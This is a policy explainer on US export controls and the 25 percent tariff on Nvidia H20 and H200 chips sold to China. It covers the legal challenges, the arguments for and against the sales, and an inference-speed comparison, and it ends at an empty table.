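In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would receive 25 percent on H200 sales, with similar terms for AMD and Intel. The earlier 15 percent share had been left as an expectation, but on January 14, 2026 Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips. The duty and BIS's new licensing rule took effect the next day. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises exporters, concluded that the two measures together carried out the December announcement.

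Neither measure would produce the payment alone. An H200 bound for China now takes the following route:

1. Nvidia cannot easily send the chip straight from Taiwan to China, because BIS still presumes denial for shipments from third countries. Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States.
2. Nvidia brings the chip into the United States, where the 25 percent duty falls due at "entry for consumption", the customs term for formally admitting goods into the domestic market.
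3. The independent laboratory certifies that the chip performs as the license application describes. To qualify, its TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to the approved buyer. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they send abroad again, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

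Ordinary American buyers do not bear the duty. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, the public sector and several other uses, and lets the commerce secretary add other exemptions. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

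The testing requirement gives the detour a security purpose, but a fairly weak one. If a laboratory needs only a sample, it could presumably test that sample in Taiwan. BIS learns little more by requiring every chip to cross the Pacific, but doing so makes every chip subject to the duty.

### Why a tariff looked safer, and what doubts remain

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports, and Congress has given the president some authority to impose tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets him "adjust" imports when the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. The secretary made that finding for semiconductors in December 2025, saying that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. The 15 percent share had no comparable basis. Because customs officers collect the tariff under a separate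 law, the government can argue that BIS charges nothing for a license.

Dong considers this separation a formality, since anyone who wants the favorable review has to pay the duty first. She also doubts that Section 232 covers the duty. The stated threat is American dependence on foreign chips, but the proclamation exempts nearly all the chips Americans depend on. It taxes chips that are about to leave the country and that came in only because BIS required it.

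In the proclamation, the administration defends the duty as a way to encourage domestic manufacturing and as the first phase of a plan that may include much broader tariffs. An H200 made in Arizona would owe no duty, so Nvidia has a reason to prefer an American factory for its Chinese orders. That incentive is small because the duty covers so few chips, but courts may well hesitate to second-guess a president on how much a measure helps national security.

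The new route also weakened the government's best defense of the old scheme, which was that the H20 could go directly from Taiwan to China and so was arguably not exported from any state. The H200 leaves from American soil. If a court considers how the charge works rather than its label as a "tariff", it will find that the charge applies because the goods are going abroad. Dong cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance for export voyages, on the ground that taxing the insurance amounted to taxing the export. The tariff therefore has a firmer basis in statute than the revenue share had, but is probably more vulnerable under the constitutional ban on export taxes.

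### The payment on $1 billion of sales

The 15 and 25 percent rates are not directly comparable, because the revenue share applies to what the Chinese customer pays, while the tariff applies to the chips' value when they enter the United States. Customs value is normally based on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country. If Nvidia buys finished chips from its manufacturers and imports them itself, that price could be well below what it charges Tencent or Alibaba.

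Suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion of chips to China. The table shows the payment under the revenue share, and under the tariff at three possible import values.

| Charge | Amount it applies to | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 15% revenue share | $1 billion | $150 million |
| 25% tariff, import value equal to sale price | $1 billion | $250 million |
| 25% tariff, import value 60% of sale price | $600 million | $150 million |
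| 25% tariff, import value 25% of sale price | $250 million | $62.5 million |

The last row is a low case based on Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75 percent in mid-2026, which implies that its products cost it about a quarter of their sale price. If the import value is below 60 percent of the sale price, the 25 percent tariff raises less than the 15 percent share would have. Trump's statement that the United States was getting 25 percent of the chips' dollar value is right only if the import value is close to the sale price.

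The tariff also comes due earlier than the revenue share. An importer owes the tariff when the chips arrive in the United States, even if China then refuses to let them in, while Nvidia owes the revenue share only after a sale. If the H200s that AsiaOne described as waiting in Hong Kong came through the United States, someone has already paid duty on them. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The duty on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales it reported for the following quarter could have been as much as $600 million.

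### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could repair. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest claim, since they pay the charge. But they have good reason not to sue, because they depend on the same government for every future license.

Dong argues that many others qualify. Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without the payments, so anyone hurt by the sales can attribute that harm to the payments. Her list includes Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which face a new competitor; American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers; AI developers whose Chinese rivals get better chips; and American buyers whose orders arrive later or cost more.

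The remedy is the weak point in these plaintiffs' case. A court could strike down the payment but leave the licenses in place, and Huawei would still face Nvidia's competition and the American buyer would still be waiting. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that the administration would stop the sales without the money, which is uncertain because officials also defended the sales on other grounds.

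States argue instead that the charge lowers their tax revenue by reducing Nvidia's taxable income. If a state taxes profits at 9 percent and attributes a tenth of Nvidia's profits to itself, a $250 million payment costs the state $2.25 million. The federal government would reply that without the deal, Nvidia would have had no profits from China to tax.

A plaintiff with standing would still have to overcome the Export Control Reform Act, which shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. Dong thinks plaintiffs can still bring constitutional claims and claims that an agency has violated a clear and specific prohibition, which the ban on license fees appears to be. In late January 2026, she was still calling for someone to bring the case. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments, which makes it harder for competitors to show imminent harm but does not affect an importer's claim to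 recover duties already paid.

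## The case for restricting inference chips

The House Democrats who wrote that no percentage of sales could justify the risk were assuming that the risk is serious. Advocates of a ban on the H20 set out their reasons for thinking so during 2025. At full strength, their argument goes like this:

1. The United States limited the arithmetic speed of chips sold to China because training ever larger models was what drove AI forward at the time. This is a historical claim, and BIS's own explanation of the 2023 rule supports it.
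2. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning now turn inference into capability. A developer with more inference capacity gets better answers from the models it has and better training for the next ones. This too is a factual claim, and the most disputed one on the list.
3. The H20 is good at inference. The Institute for Progress puts it 20 percent ahead of the H100, which China cannot legally buy. Engineers can check this by measurement.
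4. China cannot make enough chips of similar quality to do without the H20. This is a factual claim about factory output, which outsiders can only estimate.
5. Selling the H20 therefore gives up part of the American lead in AI.

Besides the four claims above, the conclusion assumes that Chinese companies would add H20s to their other chips instead of buying fewer domestic ones, which is another question of fact. To justify stopping the sales, it must also assume that the lead is worth what it takes to keep it, which is a judgment about strategy. Advocates can support a ban without claiming that it would stop China altogether. A 2025 letter to the editor in the Wall Street Journal, *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating*, describes the controls as a "speed bump" and not a "brick wall".

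Advocates also differ in their main concern. Some worry that the chips would help China build better models, some worry that China would use its existing models much more widely, and some want the factory capacity to go to American buyers. These concerns rely on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Better Chinese models

In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala describes how inference could produce better models. A reasoning model writes out solutions to problems, and the developer trains a new base model on them. The stronger base model becomes a stronger reasoning model, which writes better solutions. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as web search, need inference continuously. Some also improve from their attempts through reinforcement learning.

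The stakes are highest in Somala's account of automated research, where models design changes to the next model, run experiments and study the results. A company with twice the inference capacity could run about twice as many of these automated researchers. Somala thinks a small early advantage could compound into a decisive one. But he notes that the experiments need training capacity, so a Chinese laboratory with plenty of H20s and few better chips might have more ideas than it could test.

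In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei called for a ban on the H20 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company with an obvious interest in the matter, though he denied that controls were a way to avoid competition. He wrote that developers had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, so raising a budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and several companies could for the moment build a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to end as budgets rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, so he did not take R1 as evidence that chips had stopped mattering.

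His case rested mainly on the total number of chips China could get. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. The essay mentions the H20 only briefly, as a chip less efficient for training but more efficient for "sampling" (inference).

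This version of the case depends heavily on reinforcement learning. In a note at the end of the essay, Somala sympathetically explains why BIS had let inference chips through. If inference comes to make up 90 percent or more of the demand for AI computing, Chinese chipmakers that captured this market could spend the revenue on developing training chips. Selling China American inference chips denies them that revenue, while Chinese laboratories still go without the best training hardware. But Somala concludes that this reasoning fails once laboratories shift their computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because inference chips then help build the frontier models themselves.

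### More users, more agents and the military

Another argument against the sales doesn't depend on any of this. *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) warns that H20s would let China serve more users and run more AI agents at once, whether or not its models improved. Suppose a Chinese company and an American one have equally good models for writing software. If one has enough chips to run a million agents and the other a hundred thousand, the first can get about ten times as much work done.

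Hausenloy quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, who considered the United States and China roughly equal in algorithms and data and thought China was adding electricity supply much faster. That left chips as one of the last American advantages. This version of the argument assumes only that running AI models at scale is valuable, which few people dispute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that inference chips also support model development, because more chips mean better products, which bring in revenue that companies can spend on research.

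The military argument is a special case of this one. In July 2025, twenty former officials and policy experts signed a letter to Lutnick, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They expected the Chinese military to use H20s for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" is to adapt commercial technology for the armed forces.

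*Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025) cited procurement records showing that the Chinese military had recently tried to obtain Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robotic dogs. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote the article with Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council.

These are good reasons to expect some military use, but they don't show how many chips the military would need. Robotic dogs, for example, don't require a million H20s, and Amodei doubted that the controls were ever designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. A ban would constrain the Chinese military mainly if it needed a great deal of computing, such as to analyze surveillance footage from a whole country, or if it had to compete with civilian users for scarce chips.

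### Factory capacity for American buyers

The supply argument does not depend on any view about inference. The July letter pointed out that H20s use many of the same components and packaging facilities as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were reportedly sold out until the last quarter of 2025. The Institute for Progress noted in April that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

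The argument that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers applies mainly to chips that Nvidia has not yet made. When the government said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, Nvidia still had H20s that it had written off. Selling those to China would not have reduced the supply for American buyers unless they wanted H20s themselves.

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American customers of chips, but strong evidence that making new ones for China would. The paper assumed that manufacturers could not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could equip 75,000 B200s. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much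 arithmetic as an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times the processing power that China gained.

That figure also assumes that all those B200s would have gone to American customers. If only three-quarters did, matching the Institute's estimate of the US share of the world's AI computing power, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which is some evidence of the trade-off.

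### The argument from delay

Somala argued that the United States should restrict inference chips without waiting for everyone to agree that they matter. He estimated that export controls usually take one to two years to have their full effect, because buyers stock up beforehand and keep using the chips they have. The delay is longer for inference chips because they stay useful longer.

By Somala's figures, the arithmetic speed of AI chips grows about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grows 1.6-fold. A top chip from four years ago would therefore have about a ninth of the arithmetic speed of today's best, but nearly two-fifths of its bandwidth. It would be a poor choice for training a frontier model but could still be worth running for inference. Somala thought a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of a current one.

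Suppose Chinese companies buy a million H20s a year. If the United States waits two years for better evidence before banning sales, they will have two million more chips, most of which will keep running models long after the ban begins.

The A800 and H800, which Nvidia also made for China, are a precedent for the H20. Gregory Allen (2025) told a House committee in his testimony, *DeepSeek*, that US officials had assumed in 2022 that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China. Nvidia instead blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the thresholds until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 31, 2023, though Allen had no precise figure for the two chips' share.

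The argument from delay is a reason to restrict inference chips early if the government is going to restrict them at all, but it is not evidence that the chips matter enough to restrict. An early ban on an unimportant chip would still achieve little.

It also implies that the older Nvidia chips Chinese companies stockpiled in 2022 and 2023, and the H20s they already own, will stay useful. Somala accepts this and expects China's inference capacity to grow even with tighter controls. He also thinks that Chinese developers' efficient software could make up for much of their chip shortage. Amodei disagreed, predicting that American companies would soon adopt DeepSeek's improvements too.

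### Who asked for a ban, and in what form

Early in the dispute, on January 29, 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, asked the White House to consider controls on the H20 and on chips designed for inference, "not just training".

In April the Institute for Progress asked for a permanent rule as well as the letter that stopped the H20 shipments. It suggested that BIS either restrict any data-center chip packaged with memory that already needs a license when sold separately, or add a limit on memory bandwidth to the existing limits on TPP and performance density.

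In a July 18 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China can make in quantity, not with other American chips, as Lutnick had done in calling it Nvidia's fourth-best. He wanted a "floating" limit, set slightly above the level of current Chinese chips. This would be less strict than a ban, because American companies could sell better chips as Huawei improved. The proposal also implies that selling China a chip it could make itself does the United States little harm.

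The twenty signers of the July 28 letter asked Lutnick to keep blocking the H20 and other advanced chips. They feared that backing down would weaken export controls generally and encourage Beijing to ask for more. Five senior Democratic senators objected the same day, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). In August Pottinger and Tobin asked Trump to stop all H20 sales, block Blackwell chips and any future chips designed for China, and close the remaining loopholes.

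Support for the restrictions is broad, but many of these people relied on the same technical work. The July 28 letter cites the Institute for Progress for its claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference, and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the Institute's report, signed the letter. Moolenaar cited the same report on Tencent's use of H20s. Somala had worked for the select committee, and Amodei had written an op-ed with Pottinger. If the Institute's technical claims are wrong, much of the campaign's case is weaker than the number of signatures suggests.

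### How the H200 changed the argument

Once the H200 was offered to China, opponents of the sales could object to its use in training as well as inference. The Institute for Progress had already begun to change its argument in October 2025, when the administration was considering the B30A, a planned Blackwell chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at about half the price.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argued that halving a chip's performance restricts very little if the buyer can connect twice as many. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of the best American chips. The institute's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before Trump's announcement, put the extra cost for H200s at around 50 percent and predicted that the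 Chinese government would pay at least part of it.

The Institute now wanted to protect the American lead in total computing power. Inference was one use of that power, along with training models and supporting a larger number of well-equipped AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment likewise argued that quantity mattered most, and that selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips was very different from selling several million.

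In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Congress for legislation. It supported the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licenses for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and the SCALE Act, which would tie export limits to China's own production capacity, much as Moolenaar had proposed. The committee also reported that Chinese companies were training their most advanced models on American chips in overseas data centers and using domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. If so, Chinese chips are closest to adequate for inference, which makes the case against selling the H200 stronger than the case against selling the H20.

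The committee also wanted the government to require licenses for cloud access, to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not import. BIS took a large step toward this with a rule that took effect on November 19, two days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

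## The case for selling them

Supporters of chip sales to China mostly agree with opponents that American companies should get the best hardware first. But opponents expect that if China cannot buy the next-best chips, its companies will end up with less computing power. Supporters expect those companies instead to buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and think the United States would lose more from that than it gained.

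### Nvidia's case: the developers and their software

Nvidia's argument rests on CUDA, the software platform that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Developers have built AI tools on CUDA for well over a decade, so a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite or retune a lot of code. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said half of the world's AI developers were in China, and that China contributed more than any other country to open models, which anyone can download and run.

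Open models can create demand for chips far from where developers made the models. Suppose a hospital group in India downloads a Chinese model to summarize patient records. The group then has a reason to buy whichever chips run the model best, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's. Huang said that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

He also objected to leaving Huawei a large market without its strongest competitor. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's market share in China had gone from 95 percent to zero (Fortune, 2025). As Somala had acknowledged, revenue from a protected market can help pay for better Chinese chips.

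Huang also claimed that China already had enough computing power to do what American officials feared. Patel asked about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, of a type abundant in China. He said Chinese companies could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, because they had plenty of electricity.

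Nvidia had made a similar claim about the H20 in August 2025, when it endorsed a reply to Pottinger and Tobin in the Wall Street Journal by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* (2025), Nvidia said the controls "didn't slow China". Ginn pointed out that DeepSeek had released new models even though Nvidia had shipped no H20s to China since April. He added that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had made its breakthroughs on chips more advanced than the H20.

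This is weak evidence about the ban, which had lasted only four months, and Chinese companies still had the H20s they had bought earlier. If Z.AI relied on better chips, its progress is also weak evidence about the H20. Tom's Hardware also noted that Chinese companies had smuggled in $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months. This suggests that some buyers did not consider Huawei's chips an adequate substitute, which casts doubt on the claim that restrictions did China no harm.

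Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese companies from dominating electric cars and smartphones. Huang answered that people change cars easily, whereas computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main families of processor design, have lasted for decades. Patel also noted that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, which Huang said took a lot of work. A leading laboratory can pay for that work but a small company usually can't, so the developers who most worry US officials are probably the least dependent on CUDA.

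Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China yet make little difference to what China could do. Huang said that buyers take what is available when they have no better choice, and that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. But easier programming also saves a laboratory time and money. A larger advantage over Huawei makes Chinese companies more likely to buy Nvidia's chips, but it also means they gain more from them.

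Huang did accept limits. He told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing" and that the United States should always have the best technology, and the most of it. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, he repeated at a 2026 conference that the United States should get "the first, the most, and the best". By that standard, a Chinese order that delayed an American one would be a reason to stop selling. Huang did not think Nvidia should stop because it might eventually lose the Chinese market, since he saw no sense in conceding it in advance. Nvidia halted shipments days after Huang resigned and has not said whether it still holds his view.

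### The administration's case: a weaker chip that China still wants

On July 15, 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that H20 licenses were coming, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* quotes him as saying the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

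David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, put more weight on Huawei. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025) and agreed that the best American chips should stay out of China, but he thought a less capable Nvidia chip could still take sales from Huawei there. He also expected the sales to blunt Huawei's efforts to win a bigger share of the global market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

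The plan works only if the chip is good enough that Chinese companies prefer it to Huawei's but weak enough that American companies stay well ahead. Lutnick described that chip both as Nvidia's fourth-best and as one step ahead of what China could build. But if Nvidia improves much faster than Huawei, its fourth-best chip may be several steps ahead of anything China can build, not just one.

When Trump announced in December that he would allow sales of the H200, part of the justification was that it lagged Nvidia's latest chips by 18 months. Officials also thought Huawei could already offer systems of comparable power, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). They were referring to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of processors to make up for each one's weakness.

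Four days after the announcement, Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei". He said taking market share from Huawei had been part of the calculation, but "I think the Chinese government has figured that out". He was relying on a Financial Times report, and Beijing had not yet announced a decision, but he was conceding that Beijing could defeat the plan by keeping the chips out. Lutnick had made that more likely by describing the plan on television. Rhodium Group had warned in July that talk of addiction would strengthen Chinese officials who wanted self-reliance.

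Lutnick told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the United States would not sell China its best chips "under any circumstance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on the H200, sets out the other grounds for refusing a sale, which include delays to American orders, military use in China and poor screening of remote users.

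None of the rule's conditions concerns Huawei's market share or Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA, so the rule would not require BIS to stop the sales if they failed to weaken Huawei.

### Leicht's case: leaving China's economy out of it

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives a reason for selling the chips that would hold even if Nvidia made no money from them. He says he does not necessarily think the United States should export the H20, but he thought the administration had explained its decision badly and wanted to reconstruct the best argument for it.

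In his account, American chip controls since 2022 have aimed narrowly to stop China from developing frontier models, leaving it fairly free to use AI in its economy. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in Beijing in 2024 that the United States was not focused on holding China back. In response, the Chinese government stopped counting on American training chips and drew up plans, called AI+, to use AI throughout the economy. Those plans require few chips for training frontier models but a great deal of inference capacity.

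Leicht accepts that the H20 can improve models as well as run them. But he argues that a country that could import only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model, so banning the chip would mainly restrict deployment. If China intends to use AI in every business, restricting deployment would restrict its economy. Chinese officials might wonder whether Washington would next cut off chips for advanced manufacturing, access to American models or electrical equipment.

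They might then respond in ways that have little to do with the chip market. Leicht mentions sabotage of American AI projects, a state-run AI program, new limits on exports of critical materials or older types of chip, and faster plans to move against Taiwan. He thinks Beijing would probably respond somehow, but doesn't claim to know which option it would choose.

A country losing the race might accept that risk. Leicht is addressing people who think the United States is winning, as parts of the administration do, and who therefore have little to gain from disrupting the current situation. He also thinks the race has gone better than many analysts feared, since companies compete mainly for customers, with little secrecy or military control. He considers the downside of selling modest because he expects Chinese factories to meet the country's demand for inference chips eventually, whatever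 Washington does. In the meantime, Chinese companies using Nvidia's chips would be slower to adapt their software to Huawei's.

The premise about American policy is only partly right, because BIS also cited the use of finished models when it explained its 2022 and 2023 rules. Leicht could reply that Beijing's impression of the policy matters more than its wording.

Beijing's conduct is a bigger problem for Leicht's argument. If the Chinese government considered American inference chips essential to its economic plans, it would hardly have discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then restricted imports of the H200. Leicht blamed the early warnings against the H20 on Washington's changes of policy. That explanation is plausible for 2025 but less convincing for Beijing's restrictions in 2026, when BIS was approving H200 sales by the hundred thousand.

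The ban of April 2025 is an imperfect test of his prediction because Washington sent Nvidia the H20 letter on the same day that it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. China later restricted licenses for rare earths, but Rhodium Group attributes this to American guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls. Beijing will evidently retaliate over chips, but it is harder to say whether it would do so over inference chips in particular.

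Leicht considers a compromise in which Chinese companies rent H20s in data centers abroad. Nvidia would still earn money, and Washington could end access if it had to. He likes the idea but doubts it would reassure Beijing, which would not want its economy to run on computers that another government could switch off. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access has since made such rentals harder.

He thinks the argument's most serious weakness is that Huawei can sell more of its own chips abroad if Chinese companies fill their data centers with H20s. The administration wants other countries to build on American technology, so sales to China could help create the competitor it fears. He also admits that the argument depends on a chain of contentious premises. Evidence that the H20 was freeing Chinese chips for export, or a good reason to think that Beijing would take a ban calmly, would count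 against selling it.

His argument does not extend to the H200. Developers can train frontier models on that chip, so withholding it fits the narrow policy he wants to preserve.

### Fixed limits and rising limits

The arguments about particular chips reflect a disagreement about how export limits should change over time. Rhodium Group describes the Biden administration's approach as "freeze-in-place". The government sets a performance limit and holds or tightens it while American chips keep improving, so the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy widens every year.

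This works only as long as Chinese chipmakers stay below the limit or cannot produce much above it, so it depends on controls on chipmaking equipment. Once Huawei passes the limit, American companies can no longer compete for Chinese customers. Supporters of sales cite "foreign availability", the traditional principle that restricting a product makes little sense if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere.

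Rhodium Group calls the alternative a "sliding scale", in which the United States permits better chips as Chinese ones improve. A government could tie the limit to either the best Chinese chip or the best American one, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose the best American chip scores 800 on some measure of performance and Huawei's best scores 80. Three years later, their best chips score 3,200 and 160.

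| Rule | Limit at first | Limit three years later | Later limit as a share of Huawei's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 10% above China's best chip | 88 | 176 | 110% |
| One quarter of America's best chip | 200 | 800 | 500% |

John Moolenaar objected to the last kind of rule in a letter of August 25, 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He argued that if China could buy the fourth-best American chip, or one with half the performance of the best, Chinese buyers would benefit from every American advance. He developed his July idea of a floating limit into a "rolling technical threshold", slightly above the best chip China could make in commercial quantities. BIS would set the threshold from an annual intelligence assessment, using arithmetic speed, performance density, the speed of links between chips and memory bandwidth.

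He also proposed capping China's total computing power, including chips it made itself, at 10 percent of the American total. The cap addresses the risk that China could buy a very large number of weak chips, but it conflicts with his wish to keep China dependent on American hardware. If Chinese-made chips alone reached 10 percent, BIS would have to stop American sales just as Huawei became a serious competitor. Leicht also thinks Beijing would see a limit on total computing power as a limit on its economy.

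Rhodium Group points out another flaw in a limit that rises with Chinese progress. If the United States releases a better chip whenever Huawei improves, Beijing's support for Huawei gets it both a better Huawei chip and access to a better American one. Chinese companies would also keep investing in domestic chips in case Washington changed its policy again. The approach would work only if they preferred Nvidia's chips strongly enough to overcome that fear, Beijing let them buy, and the United States kept its controls on chipmaking machines. Without those controls, Huawei's progress would push the limit up quickly. Selling the H20 on this basis also assumes that extra inference capacity in China does little harm.

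The administration has not adopted a sliding scale. The January rule sets fixed ceilings and has no procedure for raising them, although Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The rule covers only chips that American buyers could already buy when it came out. Officials moved the limit once, to fit the H200, and would need another rule to move it again.

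A limit tied to Chinese chips would rule out selling any chip far better than those China can make in large numbers. Moolenaar opposed the H20 for that reason, while officials defended the H200 partly because they thought Huawei's systems were comparable. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how good Huawei's products are and how many it can make.

### The view that hardware limits fail anyway

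In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, doubt that any limit on hardware will work for long. They wrote in November of that year, when Chinese companies could still buy the H20 without a license. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model Tencent said it had trained on H20s.

Gupta and colleagues found several techniques in Tencent's code and documents that make a weaker chip more useful. Tencent's model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token and so needs less arithmetic. Tencent trained it largely with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can speed up training by as much as 2.5 times on an A100. Tencent also used software that divides a model among many chips, so no single chip has to hold all of it. Gupta and colleagues expect Nvidia to keep designing chips just below each new threshold,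 and Chinese engineers to keep making up much of the difference with software.

They may even understate Tencent's achievement. They credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's. But American developers can use the same techniques, some of which Google and Microsoft created. Better software lets both countries do more with each chip, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between them. Hunyuan-Large is evidence that a company can train a good model on restricted hardware, but we can't tell from it how much better the model would have been, or how much sooner it would have been ready, with H100s.

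Gupta and colleagues propose that the government identify the uses of AI that would harm public safety, set benchmarks for them, and train models on limited hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could achieve. They do not ask it to approve more sales. If the tests showed that a particular chip made a dangerous capability possible, that would be a good reason to withhold it. Gupta and colleagues also expect software to be China's biggest difficulty with its own chips. This supports Huang's claim that CUDA is hard to replace, but it also suggests that Huawei would need time to fill the gap left by a ban.

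## How fast the H20 is at training and at inference

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the Institute for Progress says it is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The 20 percent figure comes from an estimate that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published on November 9, 2023, when Nvidia had just introduced the H20.

Somala gives what appears to be the same estimate in more detail, with 20 percent more tokens per second at peak and 25 percent less delay between tokens, "at low batch sizes", meaning when a chip works on few requests at once. The Institute left out that condition, and the claim's accuracy largely depends on it.

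### One token for one user

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and the entire KV cache from memory. The cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token already in the conversation, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Each new token adds an entry to the cache, and Somala notes that in long conversations the cache can become larger than the weights.

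The chip also has to do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight for each user. Reading and calculating can overlap, so whichever takes longer sets the pace:

step time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

The roofline model estimates the shortest time the hardware allows for one step, which produces one token for every user in the batch. Real systems are slower because chips also wait for each other and for their software.

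Ignoring the KV cache for now, reading the weights of the model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20, at 4.0 terabytes a second, and 20.9 milliseconds on an H100, at 3.35 terabytes a second. For one user, the 140 billion operations take less than half a millisecond on either chip. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 is 19 percent faster because its memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher.

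That accounts for the 20 percent but not for the 25 percent shorter delay, since 17.5 milliseconds is only 16 percent less than 20.9.

### Many users at once

Few operators would devote a roughly $12,000 chip to one user. Serving more users adds little time at first, because they share each read of the weights. But each user also adds arithmetic, which takes 0.473 milliseconds on the H20 and 0.071 on the H100 at their 8-bit speeds of 296 and 1,979 trillion operations a second.

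| Users at once | H20 step time | H100 step time | H20 tokens per second, all users | H100 tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
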